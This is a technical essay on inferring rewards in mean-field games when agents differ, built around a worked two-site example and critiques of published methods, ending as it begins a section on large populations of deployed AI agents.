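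Ramponi and colleagues criticise Chen and colleagues' methods for giving no guarantee about the recovered policy, because the methods rely on an estimated mean field. The criticism is fair for finite data, since the consistency theorem in Mean Field IRL holds only in the limit of infinite data. The problem is most serious when transitions depend on the population, because an error in the estimated starting distribution can then grow by a factor of up to 1 + L_P per step in a forecast, as a copying error does.

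### When does a reward predict better?

Inferring a reward has the clearest advantage when incentives change, as with the subsidy, and it can still help when the observer is wrong about how agents choose. As we saw, if agents at the two sites always take the best action but the observer assumes logistic choice, the observer infers c = 0.25 instead of 2. After the subsidy, the true share is 55%. The inferred reward predicts 72%, which is closer than the copied policy's prediction, still 80%.

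The advantage of inferring a reward may be too small to matter when the dynamics change. If 20% of agents are sent to a random site regardless of their choice, the true share at A becomes 0.573, and the copied policy gives 0.580. An observer would need to sample about 5,000 agents just to reduce the standard error of the share to the size of this difference. Chen and colleagues compared inferred rewards with one another under changed transitions, but not with a copied policy, so their tests do not show how much inferring a reward helped.

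Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, infer unknown parameters of the rewards and the dynamics. They make the parameters an input to one larger game, so computing one equilibrium gives the policies for every parameter value. They then simulate these policies to estimate how probable the observed population flows are under each value. The method needs only population-level data, which need not include actions. It recovered the true parameters in three simulated games and outperformed an adapted version of Mean Field IRL.

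One of the paper's theorems also gives conditions under which the ambiguity of rewards doesn't matter for reproducing behaviour. It assumes the transitions are known, the observer sees the full distribution of states and actions, and this record reveals the shocks. Under these assumptions, two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations have the same equilibrium policies. Either value can therefore be used to reproduce the behaviour, but copying the observed policy would also work.

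Copying is safer when the agents are not in the kind of equilibrium the observer assumes. If everyone at the two sites acts from habit and never moves, the subsidy has no effect, so the copied share of 60% is right and the reward-based prediction of 52% is wrong.

Agents may also coordinate on a public signal, such as the route recommendations that Ramponi and colleagues mention. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by ignoring the signal. *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning* (2024) points out that earlier imitation methods assumed a Nash equilibrium instead, and develops a method for agents who cannot see future signals.

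In the two-site game with v = −3 and c = −6, for example, a daily announcement could switch the population between the equilibria with 7% and 93% at A. If the two announcements are equally common, the average share is 50%, which is also an equilibrium. An observer who pools the days and knows v would infer the correct c but predict a 50% share, which occurs on no day. A policy copied separately for each announcement would match the population's behaviour every day, as long as the announcements continue.

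## Whose objective is the representative reward when agents differ?

Most of the inference methods described so far assume that all members of a population share one reward function, and *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) still describes a mean-field game through one representative agent in a large symmetric population. If the agents have different objectives, the inference methods nevertheless fit a single reward function to the population as if every agent had it. This function, the representative reward, may not be the objective of any agent.

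### Two types that look like one

Suppose crowding has no effect in the two-site game (c = 0) and the population consists of two types of agents, each with its own reward function. Half the agents choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The share at A is then 0.6, as in the earlier examples.

Under the logistic rule, the first type values A above B by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 and the second type by ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, for an average of 0.675. An observer who assumes identical agents and no crowding infers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which is neither type's preference nor the average. Strong preferences have less effect on this estimate because choice probabilities level off near 1. If the first type's preference rose from 2.197 to 5, its members would choose A with probability 0.993 instead of 0.9, and the inferred value would rise only to 0.60.

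A subsidy that adds 0.5 to the value of B lowers the first type's probability of choosing A to 0.85 and the second type's to 0.21, so the share at A falls to 0.526. The representative reward predicts 0.476. In general, a small subsidy of size x reduces the share by about x times the average of p(1−p), where p is an agent's probability of choosing A. This average equals m(1−m) minus the variance of p across agents, where m is the mean of p. Here it is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15, so the mixed population responds about 60% as strongly as identical agents would.

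*Use of a health information exchange system in the emergency care*, a study of children's hospital visits, notes that in logistic models the effect averaged over a population is generally smaller than the effect on an individual. The same happens in the two-site game, where the subsidy lowers every agent's log-odds of choosing A by 0.5 but the population's by only 0.30.

An analyst who still believes the agents are identical can attribute the weak response to crowding, since a dislike of crowds also dampens the effect of a subsidy. Applying the formula for c to the two observed shares gives c = 2.66, with v = 2.00. This reward fits both observations exactly, even though crowding at A makes no agent worse off.

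### Telling differences from interaction

Paying only a small test group would expose part of the mistake. If the crowding were real, the group would respond more strongly than the whole population does when everyone is paid. In the mixed population, a randomly chosen test group responds exactly as the whole population does, with 52.6% at A. The analyst would have to drop the crowding cost, but might then conclude that the agents are careless, because identical agents with c = 0 and an entropy weight of 1.65 would also produce both shares.

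Records of the same agents over time provide more information. An agent at A in one period probably belongs to the first type, so it is more likely than average to choose A again. In the mixed population, 75% of the agents at A choose A in the next period, compared with 37.5% of those at B. An observer who fits one reward to these trajectories will infer a penalty for moving. If agents consider only the next period, the inferred penalty is 0.80 and the remaining preference for A is 0.29.

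Moving is free in this game, so the inferred moving cost is as fictitious as the crowding cost, but it distorts the forecast in the opposite direction. An observer who includes it predicts that the subsidy will reduce the share at A to 0.43. The actual share is 0.526, and the observer who ignored the trajectories predicted 0.476. The more detailed data made the forecast worse because the single reward function represents differences between agents as a cost of moving.

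Economists met this problem in the labour market. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because their prospects were already poor. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first explanation true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. A short-term programme that creates jobs reduces unemployment in the long run only if unemployment itself damages people's prospects.

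Heckman applied the distinction to married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, earlier work still had an important effect on current work after he controlled for unmeasured differences between the women. Improper controls for those differences greatly overstated the effect. He also reported an earlier result by Bates and Neyman on accident-prone workers, which showed that one needs individual histories to separate the two explanations because accident counts across a population are not enough.

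In the two-site game, slightly longer histories are enough to reject the moving cost as the explanation. With a moving cost alone, an agent's next choice depends only on where it is now, so agents who have spent two periods at A would be no more likely to choose it again than agents who have spent one. In the mixed population, 84% of agents who have spent two periods at A choose it again.

Histories cannot always show whether agents have different fixed tastes or are changed by their own past choices. In one example, each visit to a site makes an agent more likely to return, following the rule of the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. These histories have exactly the same probabilities as those of agents with fixed tastes drawn from a beta distribution. To tell the two populations apart, an observer would have to intervene, for example by sending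 some randomly chosen agents to site A once and watching where they go later.

Differences between sites can also distort the estimated effect of crowding. Bayer and Timmins (2005), in *Estimating Equilibrium Models of Sorting Across Locations*, study a model close to the two-site game, in which a place's value depends on the share of people who choose it and on features the researcher cannot see. A crowd in New York may mean that people like company or that New York has other attractions, and the researcher cannot tell which from choices alone. Attractive places draw crowds, so a simple regression makes crowding look less harmful than it is. In the subsidy example, unmeasured differences in taste had the opposite effect and made harmless crowding look harmful. An observer who faces both problems cannot assume in advance that the estimate of c is too high or that it is too low.

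Bayer and Timmins' remedy uses the features of the other places. A good climate in a nearby town draws people away from a town without changing that town's own hidden features, so they can estimate the effect of crowding from the resulting variation in the crowd. Their statistical guarantees require many locations, which a game with two sites doesn't have.

### Conditions for a representative consumer

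Economic models often treat all the consumers in a country as one person. The theory of when this is legitimate goes back to Gorman (1953), who looked for conditions under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. Moving a pound between consumers must then leave total demand unchanged, so every consumer must spend an extra pound in the same way. As Jackson and Yariv (2018) summarise in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, this essentially means that either any extra income goes to one particular good, or all consumers have identical preferences and buy goods in the same proportions at every income.

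Under Gorman's conditions, consumers may buy different amounts but must react equally at the margin. The two types in the two-site game don't meet this requirement, because a small subsidy moves the first type at a rate of 0.09 and the second at 0.21. Predicting the total response therefore requires knowing how tastes are distributed.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed in the 1970s that the rationality of individuals places few restrictions on their total excess demand. Excess demand is the amount that consumers want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Total excess demand inherits three properties from that of individuals: it changes continuously with prices, its total value is zero, and it depends only on relative prices. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) states Debreu's theorem that, for any function with these properties,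 there are consumers with ordinary preferences whose total excess demand equals it, as long as prices stay above some small minimum. Such a population may choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which no textbook consumer would do. Kirman and Koch found that the result holds even if all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income.

The theorem shows what can happen, but many populations behave far more regularly. In the two-site game without crowding, for instance, a payment for choosing A always raises the share of agents at A, whatever the mix of types. The observer needs a fact like this about the particular game, because it does not follow from the agents' rationality.

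Jackson and Yariv require the representative's utility function to have the same form as those of the individuals, which is closer to what inverse reinforcement learning assumes. They prove that when each agent has its own allocation, such a representative exists only if utility is linear in the allocation and the agents' differences enter as separate added terms. If everyone shares one outcome, the second condition alone is enough.

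Their example averages the utilities that two people, with constant relative risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, get from a shared reward x. The averaged utility has a relative risk aversion of 0.76 at x = 0.01, 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.24 at x = 100. It therefore describes someone whose relative risk aversion falls as the reward grows, although each person's stays constant.

The same applies to patience. If half the agents in a mean-field game have γ = 0.9 and half have γ = 0.5, the average weight on a reward one period ahead is 0.7, which is 30% less than on an immediate one. Between the tenth and eleventh periods, however, the average weight falls by only about 10%, because the impatient agents contribute almost nothing to it by then. No single discount factor fits both declines, and a method that assumes one will adjust the reward to compensate.

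An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, observed such an adjustment in simulated data. They simulated an economy of different households that could not borrow freely or finely adjust their working hours, then looked for a single household whose decisions would explain the totals. That household needed a utility function that was non-concave or changed over time. Researchers often find the same oddities when they fit a single household to US data, so these oddities need not reflect the preferences of actual households.

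Kirman, who thinks the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", concludes from cases like these that a test of a representative-agent model tests both the proposed behaviour and the claim that one agent can stand for all. If an inferred reward predicts badly, the observer does not know which of the two hypotheses failed.

### Good forecasts and bad advice

The mixed population also provides the best argument for using a representative agent. The table compares the actual share at A with forecasts from two representative rewards. One has no crowding cost, and the other has the fictitious cost of 2.66, fitted to the first two rows.

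| Subsidy for B | Actual share at A | Forecast with c = 2.66 | Forecast with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.010 |

With the fictitious crowding cost, the forecast is off by at most half a percentage point, even when the subsidy is four times the one used for fitting. Someone who only needs to predict how many agents will be at A could use this reward without knowing that there are two types.

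In some populations the representative reward is even the average of the individual ones. Suppose nobody in the two-site game chooses at random, but the agents' values of v follow a logistic distribution with mean 1.605 and scale 1. With c = 2, the share that prefers A is exactly what the logistic rule gives, so m = 0.6 again and the forecasts for any subsidy are correct. Each agent stays at its own site for good, so the representative agent's randomness doesn't describe any individual's behaviour. Differences between agents help here, since identical agents who never randomise would all jump back and forth between the sites. Kirman reports similar findings for markets, where enough variety in incomes or preferences can make total demand more regular than individual demand.

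The forecasts fail when a change separates the effects of crowding from those of taste. If half of all agents, chosen at random, left the game, the representative reward with c = 2.66 would predict that 74% of the remaining agents choose A, because its crowding cost depends on the number of agents and A would now be less crowded. The actual share would stay at 60%. Kirman gives an example from finance, in which a rule makes some investors put up more of their own money. Only those investors change their behaviour, so the representative investor is different after the rule.

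Advice based on the representative reward can be wrong even when the reward correctly predicts the population's behaviour. Economists distinguish a positive representative consumer, whose choices match total demand, from a normative one, whose welfare also measures that of the population. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) remark that only the normative one plays a meaningful role in welfare economics.

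Suppose a planner trusts the reward with v = 2.00 and c = 2.66. The best policy under this reward is to charge 1.14 for using A and share the proceeds equally. The planner expects the share at A to fall to 0.43 and the average reward plus entropy to rise by 0.14. The share does fall to 0.43, but the average falls by 0.10 because there was no crowding to relieve. Agents of the first type lose 0.46 each, and those of the second gain 0.26. If the planner instead divided the proceeds so that each agent of the first type received 0.85 and each of the second received 0.13, every agent would lose 0.10, while the planner would still expect an average gain of 0.14.

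In this example, the representative reward fits the behaviour only approximately. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that an exact fit doesn't remove the problem. A representative consumer can match total demand and still prefer one situation to another when every actual consumer has the opposite preference. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) describes a community with equal incomes in which a price doubles. Compensating all the consumers takes 56% more total income than compensating their representative. Discrepancies this large cannot occur if the representative buys goods in the same proportions at every income.

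A normative representative does exist for a wide class of populations. Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022), in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, prove this for consumers who each pick one brand and then decide how much of it to buy, including models in which tastes differ. Their proof does not extend to indivisible goods, for which budget constraints cause trouble. The two-site game has no budgets, and without crowding we can write down a suitable function:

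G(x) = average over agents of ln(1 + exp(vᵢ + x))

where vᵢ is agent i's preference for A and x is a payment for choosing A. The slope of G at x is the share at A, and its value is the average reward plus entropy, including the payment. An observer could therefore measure the shares at many payments and add them up to find how any charge affects average welfare, without identifying the types.

This calculation works only if there is no crowding. If crowding were real, the charge that harmed everyone in the planner's case would be the right policy, even though the response curve would be almost identical. The observer has to know whether agents differ or interact before using the representative reward for advice, and the shares alone give little evidence of which is true.

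### Is the representative reward a goal of the group?

Perhaps the representative reward belongs to the population as a whole, even if no member has it. Whether that makes sense depends on what it takes to have a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an interpretivist answer in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). On his view, something has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and there is no deeper fact to discover. The attribution must also let us predict more than we could without it. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this test, because we would expect it to stay there anyway.

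By this standard, a population can have a goal even if each agent considers only its own reward. In the two-site game with v = 1.605 and c = 2, the equilibrium maximises the potential F, which is the societal objective with the crowding term halved. Maximising F predicts the share at A for any subsidy, and the population returns to the maximum after a disturbance. An interpretivist therefore has good reason to say that the population pursues F.

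Such a goal need not be good for the members. A cooperative population with c = 1 maximises the same function F as the selfish one, but only the selfish population would gain from a charge for using A. The interpretivist assigns both the same goal, so we cannot tell from the goal which population needs the charge.

On this view, the answer also depends on what one tries to predict. For the mixed population, the reward with c = 2.66 predicts the shares at A well, but it fails when half the agents leave and doesn't predict which agents go where. Two individual preferences predict all of this, so an interpretivist who looks at individual records will prefer to attribute goals to the agents rather than to the population. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential function, so a population that plays it has no goal of this kind, even though every player has a goal.

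Christian List and Philip Pettit set a higher standard in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent, in their account, needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it can form attitudes as a group and get its members to act on them.

They stress that such attitudes are not simply averages or majority views. Suppose three managers will charge for site A only if it is crowded and crowding does harm. One believes both, one believes only that A is crowded, and one believes only that crowding does harm. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the charge. To act consistently, the managers need a procedure that sometimes overrides a majority. The resulting group attitude could not have been inferred from the members' opinions one question at a time.

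An equilibrium of selfish agents does not meet List and Pettit's conditions. The agents may all know that 60% are at A, but nothing in the population evaluates this share or acts to maintain it. The share returns to 60% after a disturbance because each agent looks for a better site. When everyone defects in the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, the population has no body that could recognise this as a failure. The representative reward summarises what many agents separately pursue, and calling it the group's goal would credit the population with a capacity it lacks.

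A social optimum looks more like the work of a group agent, but it can arise in several ways. If the agents have set up an office that measures the crowd, works out the best share and directs them to it, the group plausibly has the average reward as its goal. If an outside regulator reaches the same share by charging selfish agents, the goal is the regulator's. If every agent is fully altruistic and weighs the losses it causes, they all care about the same total without having decided anything together. An observer who sees only that 45% of agents are at A cannot tell these cases apart.

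A change that affects everyone equally would distinguish some of them. Suppose activity at A begins to benefit the whole population by m², as in the earlier example. Selfish agents ignore this benefit, so under a fixed charge their share at A stays at 0.45. The office would direct more agents to A until the share reached 0.60, and altruists who knew about the benefit would move there too. To tell the office from the altruists, the observer would have to find out how the agents came to their choices.

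## Can different objectives within one population be recovered?

Tracking the same individuals over time can reveal differences between agents that population shares don't show. In the mixed two-site population, half the agents choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, and crowding has no effect. In every period, 60% of the population is at A, just as it would be if every agent chose A with probability 0.6. If each agent's choices are independent across periods, a randomly drawn agent picks A twice in a row with probability (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45 in the mixed population, compared with 0.6² = 0.36 if all agents are identical.

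### What repeated choices determine

Let p be an agent's probability of choosing A, and let m be the mean of p over the population. The probability of choosing A twice is the average of p², which equals m² plus the variance of p. The extra 0.09 therefore measures how much the agents differ. The observed frequency of choosing A twice has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 agents observed twice each, and about 0.015 with 1,000.

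Pairs of choices are also enough to predict the effect of a small subsidy for B. An agent responds to the subsidy at rate p(1−p), which is also its probability of choosing A and then B. The share of agents who choose A and then B, here 15%, therefore equals the response rate of the whole population. The observer does not need to know how many types there are.

The effect of a large payment does depend on the types, which pairs of choices don't determine. Suppose 80% of agents choose A with probability 0.75 and the other 20% never choose it. As in the original population, the share at A is 0.6 and the probability of two As in a row is 0.45. But a payment of 2 for choosing A would raise the share to 0.77 in this population and to 0.87 in the original one. Observing a third choice from each agent distinguishes the two populations, since the probability of three As in a row is 0.34 here and 0.38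 in the original.

In general, a population with K types has 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K choice probabilities and K − 1 independent population shares. Each choice observed per agent adds one equation, so the observer needs at least 2K − 1 choices from each agent.

### A hidden context for each game

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, developed a method for trajectories from agents with different, unknown rewards. They give each game a hidden context z, a label with a few possible values. The reward function r(s, a, μ, z), the policy and the mean field can differ between contexts, while the transition function and the starting distribution stay the same. In each context, the policy and the mean field form an entropy-regularised equilibrium. The observer has unlabelled trajectories from all contexts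 mixed together.

The method trains an inference network q(z | τ), which estimates the probability that trajectory τ came from context z, and a reward network f(s, a, μ, z). Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The inference network assigns contexts to a sample of recorded trajectories.
2. The method estimates a mean field for each context, weighting every trajectory by the probability that it belongs there.
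3. A sampler generates artificial trajectories for each context, and a discriminator compares them with the recorded ones, as in Mean-Field Adversarial IRL.
4. The method updates all the networks.

The printed formula for the second step averages q(z | τ) over the trajectories that are in state s at time t, but mistakenly leaves out the division by the overall average of q(z | τ). With two equally common contexts, each mean field would then sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

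Without a further term, training can ignore the context. The inference network could give every trajectory the same context probabilities, and the reward network could then fit all the data with one function. In the two-site game, this function would give A an advantage of 0.405 in both contexts, the same as the representative reward.

Chen and colleagues (2024) prevent this by also maximising the mutual information between context and trajectory,

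I(z; τ) = E[ln p(z | τ) − ln p(z)]

which measures how much a trajectory reveals about its context. They cannot compute p(z | τ), so they use the inference network in its place. The method then minimises

E_z[KL(recorded trajectories in z ‖ model's trajectories in z)] − E[ln q(z | τ)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the second average is over trajectories that the model generates. If both contexts lead to the same behaviour, the inference network can only guess, and the average of ln q(z | τ) is at most ln 0.5, or −0.69. If they lead to choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and each trajectory contains ten choices, the network can be right about 99% of the time. The average then rises to about −0.04.

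This term favours rewards that make the contexts easy to tell apart, so inferring two distinct rewards is only weak evidence that the population has two types.

### Simulations and taxi prices

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the virus, malware and investment games, each with two equally likely contexts. The contexts differed in the penalty for social distancing (0.5 or 1) in the virus game, the weight on an agent's own infection (0.2 or 0.4) in the malware game, and the cost of investing (0.2 or 0.5) in the investment game. Over ten runs, the policies from the inferred rewards stayed close to the true policies. Mean-Field Adversarial IRL and the population-level method had much larger errors.

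Those two methods fit one reward to both contexts, so they were unlikely to do well. Training Mean-Field Adversarial IRL on each context separately, with the true labels, would have given a more demanding comparison. The researchers also did not test a population with only one context, or report how often the inference network chose the right context. Their test procedure, as printed, optimises the policy under the true reward function and infers only the context. This is probably another slip, but if they followed the procedure as printed, they did not test the inferred reward.

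They then applied the method to taxi pricing in New York. One month of trip records from part of Queens supplied the passenger demand, on a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Simulated drivers made 120 decisions, one every five minutes. The starting point was a mean-field model by Ata, Barjesteh and Kumar, in which a driver in area i who picks up a passenger in area j receives

r = (η^0.5265 − ηᵢ^0.5265) · f(i, j, μ)

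Here ηᵢ is the price multiplier in the driver's area, η is the most that passengers will pay, and f is the standard profit. Chen and colleagues replaced f with a neural network that also depends on a context with two values, meant to represent drivers' preferences, for example about trip length. They compared drivers' average profit under the learned policy and under the original model's optimal policy.

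| Upper price limit η | Change in passengers served | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.4% | +2.8% |
| 10 | −0.5% | +2.3% |
| 15 | −0.6% | +3.4% |
| 20 | −0.7% | +3.1% |

The gains are 11 to 16 cents a ride, and most of the lost passengers wanted short trips. However, the researchers calculated both profits with their own context-dependent profit function, which put the original policy at a disadvantage because it was optimal for a different function. The comparison does not show that real drivers have two kinds of preference, or that they would earn more.

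Changing η affects the optimal policy whenever the multipliers differ between areas. Chen and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that it has no effect because η is a constant. For areas with multipliers of 1 and 1.5, the first factor in the reward is 22% larger in the cheaper area when η = 5 but only 7% larger when η = 20, so raising this limit changes which trips are worth taking.

### Types that share a crowd

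Chen and colleagues (2024) attach the context to a whole game rather than to agents within one game, so that every game keeps its known theoretical properties. Each context therefore has its own mean field, and agents of different types do not interact. In reality, taxi drivers with different preferences compete for the same passengers, but in the model a driver responds only to the density of drivers in the same context.

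The two-site game shows the resulting error. Suppose the two types still choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, but crowding now affects their choices, with c = 2. Everyone faces the same crowd of 0.6, so v is 3.40 for the first type and 0.35 for the second. An observer who knows c but treats each type as a separate population, with crowds of 0.9 and 0.3, would infer 4.00 and −0.25, which exaggerates the difference in taste. If the first type then left, site A would become less crowded and 47% of the second type would choose it, but the observer would predict that the share stays at 30%.

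If the observer knows each agent's type, they can estimate the shared mean field from all the agents, hold it fixed as before, and infer a reward for each type separately. Labels also help the observer distinguish differences between types from interaction between agents. The subsidy of 0.5 for B lowers each type's log-odds of choosing A by the full 0.5 without crowding, but by only 0.39 with c = 2. The observer can therefore tell that the crowding cost of 2.66 is fictitious, which they could not do from the population shares alone.

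The same separation would extend the work on altruism by Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, who infer one labour cost and one altruism level for a representative agent. In their model, the slope of an agent's strategy depends on its own labour cost and not on anyone else's, so a separate regression for each type would give that type's cost. Estimating each type's altruism would need a new formula, because theirs assumes that everyone follows the same policy.

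Chen and colleagues object that models with several types of agent in one game require researchers to know the types in advance and to prove again that an equilibrium exists and is unique. Econometrics has a standard solution to the first problem. The second matters more for prediction than for inference, since an observed equilibrium evidently exists.

### Mixture estimation

A finite mixture model treats each agent's type as unknown and estimates the types from the records. If type k makes up a share wₖ of the population and follows the policy πₖ, the probability of all the recorded choices is

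Πᵢ Σₖ wₖ Πₜ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ, μₜ)

where i runs over agents and t over time. The sum over types is outside the product over time because an agent keeps its type. The mean field μₜ describes the whole population, so the types can share a crowd.

The usual way to maximise this probability is the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess about the types, calculates how likely each agent is to belong to each one, refits every type with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. In the mixed two-site population with three choices per agent, the first guess might be that two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. One round changes these values to 0.80 and 0.37, a second changes them to 0.84 and 0.31, and further rounds approach 0.9 and 0.3. The inference network of Chen and colleagues also estimates how likely each agent is to belong to each type, but with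 a neural network instead of an explicit formula.

The observer can estimate the types more precisely than it can classify individuals. With one choice per agent, the best rule assigns 20% of agents to the wrong type even if the observer knows both probabilities. With five choices the error is about 6%, and with ten it is about 1%.

A random-coefficients model replaces the list of types with a continuous distribution. For example, the researcher might assume that v is normally distributed across agents and estimate its mean and spread. The researcher then doesn't have to choose a number of types, but does have to choose a shape for the distribution, and short records give little evidence about whether that shape is right. Suppose p followed a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as in the mixed population. Three As in a row would then have probability 0.368 instead of 0.378,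 and an observer would need about 10,000 agents to detect the difference reliably.

Even when the types are known exactly, they can behave differently while having the same objective. If one type chose A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, both could value A above B by 1, with entropy weights of 0.46 and 2.47. The second type would just be more careless, and a payment to a small test group from each type would reveal this. Carelessness cannot be the whole explanation for the original types, because one chooses A more than half the time and the other less than half.

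### Several populations in one game

Different types can be modelled as separate populations that interact in one continuous game. Each population i has its own density μᵢ, expected total cost uᵢ, running cost Fᵢ and terminal cost Gᵢ, where Fᵢ and Gᵢ may depend on the densities of all the populations. Ren, Soedjak and Wang (2025), in *Unique determination of cost functions in a multipopulation mean field game model*, proved what they believe to be the first uniqueness theorems for the inverse problem of recovering the cost functions in this setting.

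Their first theorem assumes that the observer can measure every population's expected total cost from every starting place, for all small initial densities. These data determine all the running and terminal costs. As with a single population, the proof adds small groups to an empty region, but it adds them to one population at a time to separate the populations' effects.

The conditions rule out the two-site example, where the two types in the mixed population differ only in v. Costs must again be zero where nobody is present, so populations can differ only in how they react to one another's densities.

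Data on one population can sometimes reveal the costs of the others. Ren and colleagues (2025) prove this for two special cases, in one of which all populations have the same cost functions, so their objectives do not differ. Recovery is impossible in general, because if a population does not affect any of the others, their data contain no information about its costs.

The other case allows different objectives, but the costs may depend only on densities, not on location, and there is no terminal cost. If the observer measures only population 1 and every population is evenly spread, the measured cost is again T·F₁, so the observer can recover the whole function F₁ by varying the densities.

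To learn about population 2, the observer adds a wave to the density of population 1. Population 2 moves in response, by an amount that depends on its own cost function, and its movement changes the cost to population 1. The size of this change is proportional to

(effect of population 2 on F₁) × (effect of population 1 on F₂)

The observer already knows the first factor and can divide by it if it is not zero. The theorem therefore requires F₁ to respond to each population's density as the first few agents arrive. Repeating the argument with more small groups recovers the rest of F₂.

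The printed proof gives population 2 the wrong initial response, which should be zero because no one has moved yet. With the correct function the effect is still never zero, so this step of the argument still holds. But the effect is small. For example, suppose that on a circle of length 1 with T = 1, both factors are 1, F₁ responds equally strongly to its own population, and population 2 is spread evenly at a density of 0.1. The effect of a one-wave pattern through population 2 is then about 1,600 times smaller than its direct effect on population 1's costs.

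Ren and colleagues leave open whether data from one population are enough when costs also depend on location. Liu and colleagues (2025) include the first theorem and the case of shared costs in their book. They describe extension to more general conditions as a challenging question.

Population statistics cannot easily replace measured costs. In linear-quadratic games with normally distributed states, the mean and covariance describe the whole population. But *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs via Mean Field Trajectories* (2026) shows that different parameters can generally produce the same mean and covariance over time. Dividing the population into types adds more unknowns.

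### Unequal influence

Some populations include one agent that influences all the others, such as a dominant firm among many small ones. *Local well-posedness of general mean field game master equations* (2026) treats a game with a major player and a population of minor players. The major player's state affects how each minor player's state changes, and the distribution of the minor players affects the major player. In equilibrium, the major player's strategy is optimal given the population, and the minor players' strategy is optimal given both the population and the major player.

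The paper solves the forward problem, but the two conditions suggest a way to divide the inverse problem. An observer could infer the minor players' reward as before, with the major player's state as an extra input. The major player's reward is harder to infer because each run of the game provides only one trajectory of its behaviour.

In a graphon game, each agent responds to its own weighted average of the population instead of a common mean field. The weights come from a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of the interaction between agents at positions x and y in a very large network. In *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) estimate the graphon, the transitions and the reward functions from sampled agents, and prove convergence rates both when the agents' positions are known and when they are not. They aim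 to compute an equilibrium of a game with an unknown network, not to explain recorded choices.

In a network, a difference in neighbours can look like a difference in objectives. Suppose each half of the two-site population responds only to its own members. A single reward function, with v = −2.37 and c = −5.07, then produces both observed behaviours. Everyone likes company equally, but one group has 90% of its members at A and the other has 30%. An observer who assumed that everyone responds to the whole population would infer two different tastes from the same records. The 30% split would be slightly unstable, however, so that group's reaction to small disturbances could count against the single-reward explanation.

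### What the observer must know in advance

| Method | Data | Known or chosen beforehand | Can types share a crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context variable | Unlabelled individual trajectories | Possible values of the context | No |
| Separate inference for each type | Individual trajectories | Every agent's type | Yes |
| Finite mixture | Several choices from each agent | Number of types | Yes |
| Random coefficients | Several choices from each agent | Shape of the distribution of tastes | Yes |
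| Ren and colleagues' first theorem | Expected total costs of each population, for all small initial densities | The populations and their separate densities, the noise and the cost of movement | Yes |

The context and mixture methods also assume that each agent keeps its type throughout its record. If 10% of the agents in the mixed population switched type each period, an agent's consecutive choices would both be A with probability 0.43, and its choices ten periods apart would both be A with probability 0.37. With permanent types, the probability would be 0.45 however far apart the choices were. An observer with long enough records can therefore detect the switching.

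An observer who does not check whether agents switch types can be confidently wrong. Suppose an agent spends half of 100 periods as each type and chooses A 60 times. A model with permanent types would favour the second type by odds of about 150,000 to 1, although the agent belonged to it only half the time. Longer records would make the odds more extreme.

The remedy is to treat the type as a hidden part of the agent's state. All agents then share one reward function that depends on this hidden state, and the observer has to estimate how often agents switch type. Forecasts also need to allow for changes in how often they switch. If types are permanent, the subsidy of 0.5 for B lowers the share at A to 0.526. If the subsidy makes agents of the first type switch twice as often as those of the second, a third of the population will eventually belong to the first type, and the share at A will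 fall to 0.42.

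## Do large populations of deployed AI agents fit the model?

Software companies use the term "AI agent" for a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions. It reads a task, runs a command or sends a message, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released figures in September 2026 on how many agents it runs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number as over 30,000.

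Populations may become much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could simultaneously run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. They base this on projected memory-chip shipments and warn that demand may not keep up with supply.

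Large deployments have enough agents for the model. If 30,000 agents chose independently in the two-site game, the share at A would typically fluctuate by only 0.003. Whether the model's other assumptions hold depends on how the agents interact, what they have in common and how they choose.

### Records and reruns

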